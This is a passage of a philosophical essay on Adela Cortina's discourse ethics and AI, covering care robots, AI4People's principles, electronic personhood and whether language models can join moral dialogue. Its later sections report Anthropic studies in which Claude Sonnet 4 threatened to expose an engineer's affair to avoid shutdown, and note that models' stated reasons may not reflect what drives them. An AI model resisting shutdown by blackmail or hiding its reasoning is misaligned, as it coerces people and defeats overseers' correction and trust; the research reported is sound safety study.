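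2. They collected particular cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action.
3. A learning program abstracted a general principle from those cases.
4. The robot applies the principle. It accepts a refusal unless accepting would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. In that case it insists, or informs a supervisor.

The Andersons think a machine should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, whom Cortina follows for part of the chapter, objects that they trust experts too much and should ask the people affected. Misselhorn would study how much weight elderly people themselves give to autonomy, health and privacy. This is an improvement, but if the study looks for patterns in their answers, it is another survey, and Cortina's objection to the Moral Machine applies to it too.

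This example, which is not Cortina's, shows how the two levels might apply to one resident. Carmen is 84 and refuses her diuretic whenever the home organises a bus trip, because she would need a toilet every half hour. Under the Andersons' principle, Nao may have to report her if the missed doses put her health at risk. Alternatively, the home could call a meeting about the robot. Carmen explains about the bus, though her roommate would rather not hear about anyone's toilet needs. The doctor answers that she can safely take the pill four hours late but must not skip it two days running. A night carer points out that late pills mean more trips to the toilet after midnight, when only two people are on duty.

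They might agree that the robot will show its reminders on a screen, offer a later time within the doctor's limit, and call a nurse only when that limit has passed. No ethicist could have written this rule alone, because it depends on the bus, the night shift and the roommate. The framework also limits what the meeting may decide. The participants could not have the robot hide the pill in Carmen's yoghurt, even if everyone but Carmen voted for it.

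Specialists in care robots ask for something similar. The roboticist Torras argues in *Robótica asistencial* that everyone involved should take part while engineers conceive, develop and introduce these machines. In *Repensar la robótica y la inteligencia artificial*, Vallès-Peris (2021) also calls for permanent public scrutiny, which suggests that a single consultation before a robot is introduced is not enough.

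The method is weakest for residents with advanced dementia. They cannot argue, so other people must judge what they could accept, and a tired carer or a worried son may prefer a quiet resident. A good outcome then depends largely on compassion, which Cortina added to discourse ethics.

### Five principles that experts wrote

For the content of the framework, Cortina turned in 2019 to AI4People, a group of experts that the Atomium European Institute had brought together. It had published five principles in December 2018. Four of them come from medical ethics, and the group added explicability. She explains them as follows:

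- **Beneficence.** Put technical progress at the service of all human beings and of the planet's sustainability.
- **Non-maleficence.** Prevent harm, including the misuse of personal data and submission to machine decisions that no human supervises.
- **Autonomy.** Keep control and significant decisions in people's hands, and use intelligent systems to strengthen people's capacity to direct their own lives.
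- **Justice.** Distribute the benefits fairly, so that access to technology does not divide humanity in a new way.
- **Explicability.** Make systems intelligible to those they affect, and make someone answerable for them.

She keeps the same five in her 2024 book, where Martínez-Villa (2026), in *Reseña*, identifies them as her normative proposal.

This framework poses an obvious difficulty for a defender of discourse ethics. Its thirteen authors, most of them academics, compared existing lists of principles and looked for what they had in common. They did not consult the people affected by AI, such as Carmen.

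The best reply comes from Domingo García-Marzá, a philosopher at the Universitat Jaume I in Castellón who has long worked with Cortina. In *Ética digital discursiva*, García-Marzá (2023) agrees that principles cannot bind anyone merely because many documents share them. He thinks the documents overlap because they record what people have learned from history about protecting human dignity, and that the principles are conditions for respecting everyone's equal dignity in digital life. If so, the experts resemble grammarians, who write down rules that speakers already follow and whose mistakes those speakers can point out.

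This works well for autonomy and explicability, because people who cannot decide for themselves or find out what is happening to them cannot take part in a dialogue as equals. It works less well for the list as a whole. Four months after AI4People, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published its own guidelines for trustworthy AI, which had only four principles and left out beneficence. García-Marzá finds this omission incomprehensible in a document that refers to well-being so often. Since two groups of experts working on much the same subject produced different lists, their reconstructions are evidently fallible, and Cortina has to let those affected amend the framework itself as well as the rules made under it.

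### From explicability to participation

García-Marzá mainly criticizes how the Commission's experts understood explicability. In their guidelines, it means that developers should be open about what a system does and, where possible, explain its decisions to the people affected, so information flows only from developers to those people. The guidelines also allow less explanation depending on the context and how serious an error would be, and García-Marzá asks who decides how serious an error is.

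He concludes that explicability requires both transparency and participation. People need to be able to influence which data a system uses, what counts as a harm, and which disadvantages are worth bearing. Sarah Wysocki, the dismissed teacher, had neither transparency nor a say in these decisions.

García-Marzá supports the step with Kant's principle of publicity. In its negative form, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with being made public. In its positive form, a maxim that needs publicity to succeed agrees with both right and politics. García-Marzá takes this to mean that a policy based on such a maxim needs the public's approval as well as its knowledge. His example is an AI system that depends on people's trust.

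He infers from the negative form of Kant's test that secret algorithms cannot be ethical. This inference is too hasty, because the test applies to the maxim, not to every detail of its execution. A tax office can announce that it uses software to select suspicious returns and defend the policy in public, yet keep the exact triggers secret so that fraudsters cannot avoid them.

Another of his criticisms, that the guidelines call the involvement of all human beings neither possible nor desirable, rests on a misreading. The passage he cites is about human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, for instance each time a filter sorts an email, and the experts were surely right about that. His criticism is stronger when he observes that they merely recommend consulting the people a system may affect, although they say that trust depends on including them.

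To make participation real, he proposes that organisations adopt a public code of ethics, an ethics committee that includes the various affected groups, an open channel for anyone to raise concerns or suggestions, and an external audit. He admits that a committee is only as trustworthy as its members and mentions the "fiasco" of Google's ethics committee. But he gives his own committee the tasks of advising, handling complaints and training staff, none of which includes the power to stop a project.

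### Citizens decide, experts advise

An ethics committee can at most influence its own organisation. For AI as a whole, Cortina's 2026 address takes up a proposal, which she attributes to many authors, for the United Nations to promote a deliberative democracy on the global governance of AI. Citizens would take part, experts would advise them, and all the deliberators would be human. She agrees with the proposal's premise that those affected, rather than a small group of powerful companies, should decide where technology is heading.

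Cortina sketches this proposal without saying how the UN would choose the citizens, which questions they would settle, or what would happen if a government ignored them. Two existing processes give some idea of what the answers would have to look like.

In 2025 OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and reported the results in *Collective alignment* (2025). That year the UN General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Calvo holds that a dialogue about norms must include all those affected, give them equal opportunities to argue, and be reciprocal, meaning that everyone's interests are open to criticism from the rest. Cortina does not apply these conditions to either process, but they are a fair test of both if one also asks whether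 the results are binding.

OpenAI recruited just over a thousand people from various countries, all of whom had to be able to work in English. They took part as individuals, but they were a tiny share of the people its models affect. The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member state, including many where no large AI company has an office, and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. Ordinary citizens cannot take part as individuals, so they depend on their government or an organisation to speak for them, and a government that censors its citizens is unlikely to do so.

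**Could participants give and demand reasons?** OpenAI's participants ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their rankings. The company compared their judgements with its document, turned disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some of them, and explained why it held others back. For example, many participants were willing to let the models write political material tailored to individuals, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of mass persuasion. This was a real exchange of reasons, which the Moral Machine did not offer, but it stopped after one round. The participants could not question OpenAI's answer or argue with one another, and they had not chosen the questions.

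In the Global Dialogue, delegates can answer each other in person, and a scientific panel of forty experts supplies them with evidence but may not prescribe policy. This is close to the role Cortina wants for experts. However, the General Assembly allowed at most two days a year for the Dialogue, so nearly 200 governments could each speak for only a few minutes, even if no one else spoke.

Neither the Global Dialogue nor OpenAI's survey produced a binding result. The Global Dialogue leads to a summary by its two chairs, which no state or company has to follow. OpenAI did change its document, so a thousand people had some effect on models that hundreds of millions use, but the company decided which changes to accept and could later revise them. In October 2026 it reorganised the whole document, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version drops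 much of the detailed guidance on style and arranges the rest under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of these have rough counterparts among AI4People's principles, though justice is not on the list. OpenAI still sets the firm boundaries within which its models serve people's wishes.

OpenAI's consultation had more influence on an actual system, but the Global Dialogue is more plausibly representative of the world. Cortina's proposal needs both qualities, and nobody has yet combined them.

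### Power, cost and speed

The most serious objection to her proposal is that the powerful do not need to take part. A company can consult the public when this improves its reputation and stop when acting on the answers becomes expensive. García-Marzá warns against such "ethics washing", the use of moral language to cover up injustice. People who do take part may also feel pressure to stay silent. Carmen's night carer, for example, may keep her objection to herself if the manager who renews her contract is in the room.

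Cortina's theory already contains part of the answer, a duty to help others become able to defend their interests. In practice this would mean paying for independent advice and protecting people who object. It does not help against a company that declines to take part in the dialogue. In the 2024 book she notes that states can enforce laws only within their borders, so a global ethics has to rely on other motives, such as professional codes, international agreements and shared convictions. These seem rather weak given how much money is at stake.

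The example from Kant that closes Cortina's 2026 address is more useful to her case. She recalls his claim that even a people of devils would prefer the rule of law to a state of nature if they were intelligent. Kant's devils want laws for everyone because each would secretly like to be the exception. The example therefore supports binding rules more than goodwill. If citizens deliberate under the UN, governments would have to turn the citizens' conclusions into national law before a reluctant company had any reason to follow them.

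Cost is a more practical problem. A home with forty residents can hold a meeting, but a manufacturer that sells to two thousand homes cannot hold one in each, and a worldwide deliberation would need interpreters, travel money and paid leave. García-Marzá anticipates the charge of naivety. He borrows Kant's observation that when "all" decide, they are never quite all, and treats the agreement of everyone affected as a standard that institutions can approach but not reach. This is reasonable, but he gives no way to judge how close they must come, and a company could describe almost any survey as progress. The two-level method reduces the cost somewhat, because a home can start from rules that others have worked out and discuss only what is different about its own residents.

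Speed is a harder problem, partly because Cortina wants it herself. In 2019 she warned that countries that stay out of AI will lose influence, and that Europe had fallen painfully behind. She also conceded that the duty not to harm is very difficult to follow when a competitor will sell the product anyway. Following the European guidelines, she hopes that trustworthy products will give Europe a competitive advantage, but she gives no evidence that buyers reward trustworthiness enough to make up for a delay.

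A better reply, which Cortina does not make, is that some decisions are easier to undo than others. Carmen's home can try out a rule for reminders and change it a few days later, so it loses little by starting before everyone has spoken. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so people who object afterwards can only discuss how to deal with its effects.

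## Can an AI system take part in the dialogue? Electronic persons and language models

Every participant is human in the worldwide deliberation that Cortina wants the United Nations to organise. She needs a reason to exclude AI systems, because language models can now raise and answer objections in the first person. European politicians faced an early version of this question years before chatbots became fluent, when they were trying to decide who should pay for accidents with robots.

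### A legal status for robots

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux (2016), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft report for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, considered robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. If such a robot injures someone, the victim may be unable to prove a manufacturing defect or find a person who could have foreseen the harm. Delvaux asked the European Commission to study six remedies, most involving insurance and compensation funds. The last was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", with specific rights and obligations, including a duty to make good any damage they caused.

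According to Fortune (2016), the German industry association VDMA found the proposals too complicated and too early. When the European Parliament (2017) adopted its resolution the following February, members kept electronic persons only as an option for "the long run". They removed the mention of rights and added that, for now, a human must be responsible.

This did not satisfy the critics. RENFORCE Blog (2018) recounts that Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to drop the idea. More than 150 experts had signed it by April 2018, and Euronews (2018) quotes them calling the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Gizmodo reproduces their main reasons. They thought science fiction and sensational press announcements had led the Parliament to overrate even the most advanced robots. They argued that a robot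 could not have the legal status of a company, because a company is directed by human beings. Nor could it have the status of a natural person, because it would then hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would contradict Europe's human rights charters.

Cortina is glad that the proposal failed, and she agrees that people exaggerate what robots can do. But she thinks the argument about human rights is bad. If a robot really were a person, it would have those rights, and people would have to extend the existing declarations or write new ones. Having these rights is a consequence of being a person, so it cannot count as an objection to recognizing robots as persons. A slave owner could have pointed out that persons have a right to wages, but that would not have been evidence that his slaves were not persons. The sociologist James Hughes made much the same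 complaint to Gizmodo when the letter appeared, calling the argument circular.

In fairness, the signatories were advising on a change to civil law, and a law that conflicts with a human rights charter faces a serious legal problem whatever its philosophical merits. But Delvaux had not proposed to treat robots as natural persons, and had even described their autonomy as "purely technological".

Cortina also objects, more practically, that the money will come from the owners anyway, so the label "electronic person" only hides who is responsible. Another of Delvaux's six options partly supports this suspicion, since it would have let makers and owners limit their liability for property damage to the amount in the robot's compensation fund. Cortina's remark that robots own nothing is less convincing, because under the draft a robot's earnings might also have been paid into its fund. Lawmakers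 could let robots own assets, as companies do, without believing that robots are conscious.

### Her argument from responsibility

The moral question is whether a machine could be a person in fact. Cortina's argument that it could not has roughly these steps:

1. Machines have functional autonomy, which Cortina would rather call "external independence". She thinks an "autonomous" weapon is no more autonomous than a landmine.
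2. Moral autonomy, in Kant's sense, is the capacity to set one's own ends and to act on laws that one could will for everybody. People recognise dignity in beings that have it.
3. Such a being can view the world as an observer, in the third person, and can also take part in it in the first person, addressing others who address her.
4. As participants, people ask one another for reasons. Someone who asks for a reason assumes that the other person could have acted differently, so responsibility comes to light in this exchange.
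5. Machines cannot take the participant's perspective. They are therefore not responsible for what they do, and they cannot be persons.

The drummer from the quarrel over noise can take either perspective on his neighbour's complaint. As an observer he may explain it by her light sleep or her bad week at work, while as a participant he has to ask whether she is right. Following Habermas, Cortina adds that he cannot remain an observer indefinitely, because "she is a light sleeper" is also a claim he would have to defend to other people.

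The weak point is step 5. In 2025 Cortina supported it by saying that machines do not communicate and that generative AI cannot reveal any intention behind its "actions". In her 2026 address, she says that machines cannot take the first-person perspective because they lack real autonomy, but also that dialogue is where one discovers whether they have autonomy. Both statements could be true, because an inability that shows up in dialogue could reveal the lack of autonomy that causes it. But then the inability has to be shown in dialogue, and Cortina describes no conversation in which a model fails to take the first-person perspective. Using the word "I" cannot be the test, since any chatbot would pass.

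### Why she thinks understanding needs a living body

Cortina's other argument concerns the body. In 2025 she returned to *The Island of Doctor Moreau* and gave a further explanation of why the animals never became human. She suggested that they would have needed a human body, and the moral sense that comes with it, to understand a moral law. She relies on Kant, who listed four natural dispositions that people need to be receptive to duty: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and self-respect. Cortina compares them to antennae, because a being without them could not receive the moral law, even though the law's validity does not depend on them. By 2026 she had extended the requirement to intelligence in general, which in her view needs a biological body to find its place in the world and take a position on it.

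Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive whom she cites, considers this sort of view discrimination against beings made of silicon. Her evidence leaves him room to object. Moreau's animals were made of flesh and blood, so the novel suggests at most that a living body is not enough. Kant described what humans need to be moral, which leaves open whether another kind of being could be moral in a different way.

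Discourse ethics contains a better argument, although Cortina does not put it this way. The universalisation principle (U) works as a test only because those affected have something at stake. For Carmen, the care-home resident, the rule about pills affects her heart, her bladder and her day out. A system that loses nothing whichever rule is chosen could accept any of them, so its agreement would be worthless as a test. On this argument, vulnerability is what matters. Living bodies are the only uncontroversial examples of it, but the argument does not rule out others.

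### Danaher's case for judging by behaviour

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should judge machines by the standard they already apply to each other. Cortina discusses him in connection with Zheng Jiajia, a Chinese engineer who in 2017 "married" a robot he had built. Danaher thinks a sophisticated machine could be a proper object of love. Cortina doubts it, because love involves a free choice and someone has programmed the robot to love its owner.

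Danaher set out his general position, ethical behaviourism, in "Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle" (2020). He allows that moral status may depend on consciousness or the capacity to suffer, but nobody can observe these directly in anyone else. A woman infers her husband's affection from what he says and does over the years. If a robot behaved the same way just as consistently, Danaher argues, it would be arbitrary to accept the inference for the husband and refuse it for the robot. The robot's design does not settle the matter, since evolution and upbringing helped shape the husband's affections too.

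Cortina's distinction between observer and participant gives her a serious answer to Danaher. He describes people as an observer would, so he misses the relationship in which they hold each other responsible. When the tenant knocks, her neighbour answers her without first inferring from her behaviour that she probably has a mind.

This is a good description of how people live together, but people also answer chatbots without making inferences first, and they may be making a mistake. To find out, they would have to pause and examine the evidence, which raises Danaher's question again.

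Language models make this question hard to answer. A limping dog has probably hurt its paw, because it can't have learned to limp from human writing. A language model, however, has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain, love and conviction, so it would express all three convincingly whether or not it felt or believed anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, two philosophers who work on animal minds, call this the gaming problem. A behaviourist can accept the point and ask for better evidence, namely behaviour that imitation of human writing would not explain.

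### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel on machines that talk

In *Communicative AI* (2025), the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that language models fit badly into the two-thousand-year-old division between persons and things. The models are not persons, but they are not ordinary objects either, because they talk to us. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also announce the death of "logocentrism".

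Cortina takes logocentrism to be Aristotle's view that only human beings have *logos*, the speech in which they deliberate about what is just. But Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher who made the term famous, used it to mean the belief that words get their meaning from the speaker behind them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel draw on Derrida, and their case is stronger when the term is read in his sense. People understand anonymous pamphlets and argue with authors who died centuries ago. If readers can find meaning in a text without access to the mind behind it, the absence of a mind would not make a chatbot's sentences meaningless.

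This creates a difficulty for discourse ethics in particular. Apel's basic norm covers all beings capable of linguistic communication, and a language model may seem to be one of them. Suppose Carmen's care home uses a language model to check its draft rule on reminders, and the output includes the objection that residents with poor eyesight will not be able to read the screen. The objection is good, and the people at the meeting have to deal with it.

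Wellmer's distinction between considering arguments and considering people offers a solution, though Cortina does not use it here. The people at the meeting have to answer the objection whatever its source, but they owe that answer to the residents who cannot read the screen. They do not owe the model a vote, or an apology if they decide against larger type. A language model can therefore supply arguments to a dialogue without being a valid interlocutor. On this view, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would be right that a language model is no ordinary object, and Cortina would still have a reason to accept only people as participants.

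### Her reply, and which parts of it are factual

Cortina answered them in February 2026. She later revised the text, since the posted version cites Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which appeared that May. She replies that a language model calculates which word is likely to come next, and sometimes picks a less likely one, which makes it look original. In her view, it understands nothing it writes and has no intention to communicate. She borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of AI as agency without intelligence. She adds that animals and rivers had blurred the old line between persons and things long before ChatGPT. She concludes that there is too little evidence to credit the models with consciousness, intentions or reciprocity, so people cannot treat them as valid interlocutors.

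New evidence can overturn Cortina's factual claims that each system is competent only in a specific area, that it cannot grasp the context in which it applies a principle, and that no general intelligence exists apart from the human kind. Better software would not refute her philosophical claims that a responsible agent must be able to act from duty, that understanding requires a living body, and that a partner in dialogue must be able to answer for what it says.

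Cortina's 2025 claim that intelligent systems work in separate fields, such as elderly care, vehicles, pets and warfare, is out of date, as are her similar remarks of 2022. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company set its language model Claude to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models. For all ten kinds, it found fixes that improved results on the chosen tests without making the models less capable. That is hard to reconcile with competence in one narrow field. Saying that a model only predicts words does not defend her claim, because that leaves open how much work goes into choosing each word.

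The same experiment does not refute Cortina's claim that AI cannot define which ends are worth pursuing, since people chose the ten problems. Murcia.com's *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* (2026) reports that she told an audience in Cartagena on 29 October that AI cannot do this "because it is not intelligent", and that intelligence belongs only to human beings. This is stricter than her 2025 address, in which she wanted to speak of "intelligences" in the plural and included those of animals and even plants.

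The Cartagena remark that AI cannot choose worthwhile ends because it lacks intelligence is also circular if intelligence means what Cortina said it did earlier that year, which was mainly deciding which problems are worth solving. A language model will readily propose ends if asked, and some of its proposals may be sensible. Her theory gives a better reason for not letting it choose, which is that the people who must live with an end should be the ones to accept it, however good the machine's suggestions are.

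### Teaching a model the reasons behind a rule

Moreau's animals could recite the law without understanding it. Researchers at Anthropic have studied something similar in language models. Their older model Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from shutting it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting this.

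The researchers began with about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Training on these reduced the model's rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about its values. The researchers then tried conversations much less like the test, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Anthropic's "constitution", a document on how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice reduced misbehavior as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the reasoning was crucial, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit the constitution.

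This counts against the idea that a model can only copy behaviour it has seen, because lessons about other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted in its own. In a related experiment, models that could recall more of the constitution tended to do better on the blackmail test, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

It is much weaker evidence of understanding in Cortina's sense. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong connects it with privacy, coercion and legitimate oversight, and a system could learn to use those connections without regarding any reason as binding on itself. The "reasoning" in these experiments was also the explanation in the visible answer, which may differ from whatever produced the choice. The researchers adjusted the model until its behaviour improved rather than convincing it of anything, which in Cortina's vocabulary is closer to instrumental reason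 than to dialogue. Children do not consent to their upbringing either, but they can later reject what their parents taught them and explain why. A comparable test for a model would be whether it could criticise its constitution for good reasons and stand by the criticism under questioning.

After training on the constitution, models gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked "what do you think" or "what does Claude think". The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. This matters for the first-person perspective because someone who asks for reasons needs to know whose reasons she is getting.

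Some evidence suggests that models can report on their own states, but it is patchy. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model named the concept about a fifth of the time.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) also cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their stated reasons may become a worse guide to what they do. Kutasov and colleagues found unusually good transfer, but they tested a limited set of situations and do not claim to have ruled out failures in others.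 The two accounts are compatible. Teaching reasons seems to generalize better than teaching examples, but not well enough for anyone to rely on what the model says.

### Those affected who cannot argue

If only those who can answer for their claims are valid interlocutors, infants and animals seem at risk of being excluded along with machines. Cortina protects both, but in different ways. Infants are already persons under her phrase "actual or virtual", so adults must argue on an infant's behalf and ask what the infant could accept. A talking toy that records everything in the nursery illustrates this, though the example is not Cortina's. The parents may have agreed to the recordings, but their daughter will one day be old enough to object, and the people who make the rules can try to anticipate her objections.

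Suppose a town wants its robot lawnmowers to work at night, when people have left the parks but hedgehogs are active. Unlike a child, a hedgehog will never be old enough to take part in the dialogue. Cortina's duty to animals obliges the residents to consider the hedgehogs, but only the residents participate, and they may weigh the animals' safety against other goods, which they may not do with a child's dignity. Cortina reports that other philosophers go further, with Martha Nussbaum counting animals that can feel as persons in a broad sense and David DeGrazia calling great apes and dolphins "borderline persons", but she adopts neither position.

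The word "virtual" is hard to apply to a human being who will never be able to speak or argue. If Cortina includes him because members of his species usually can, then his inclusion depends on biology, and Gawdat could repeat his complaint. She could instead appeal to compassion and to the life that other people share with him. That fits her ethics of cordial reason better, but it makes it harder to justify including him and excluding a dolphin.

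Her treatment of animals is useful in a way she does not mention, because it separates whether a being deserves protection from whether it can take part in the dialogue. If researchers found good evidence that an AI system could suffer, people could owe it protection, as they do the hedgehogs, before anyone had decided whether it could answer for its claims.
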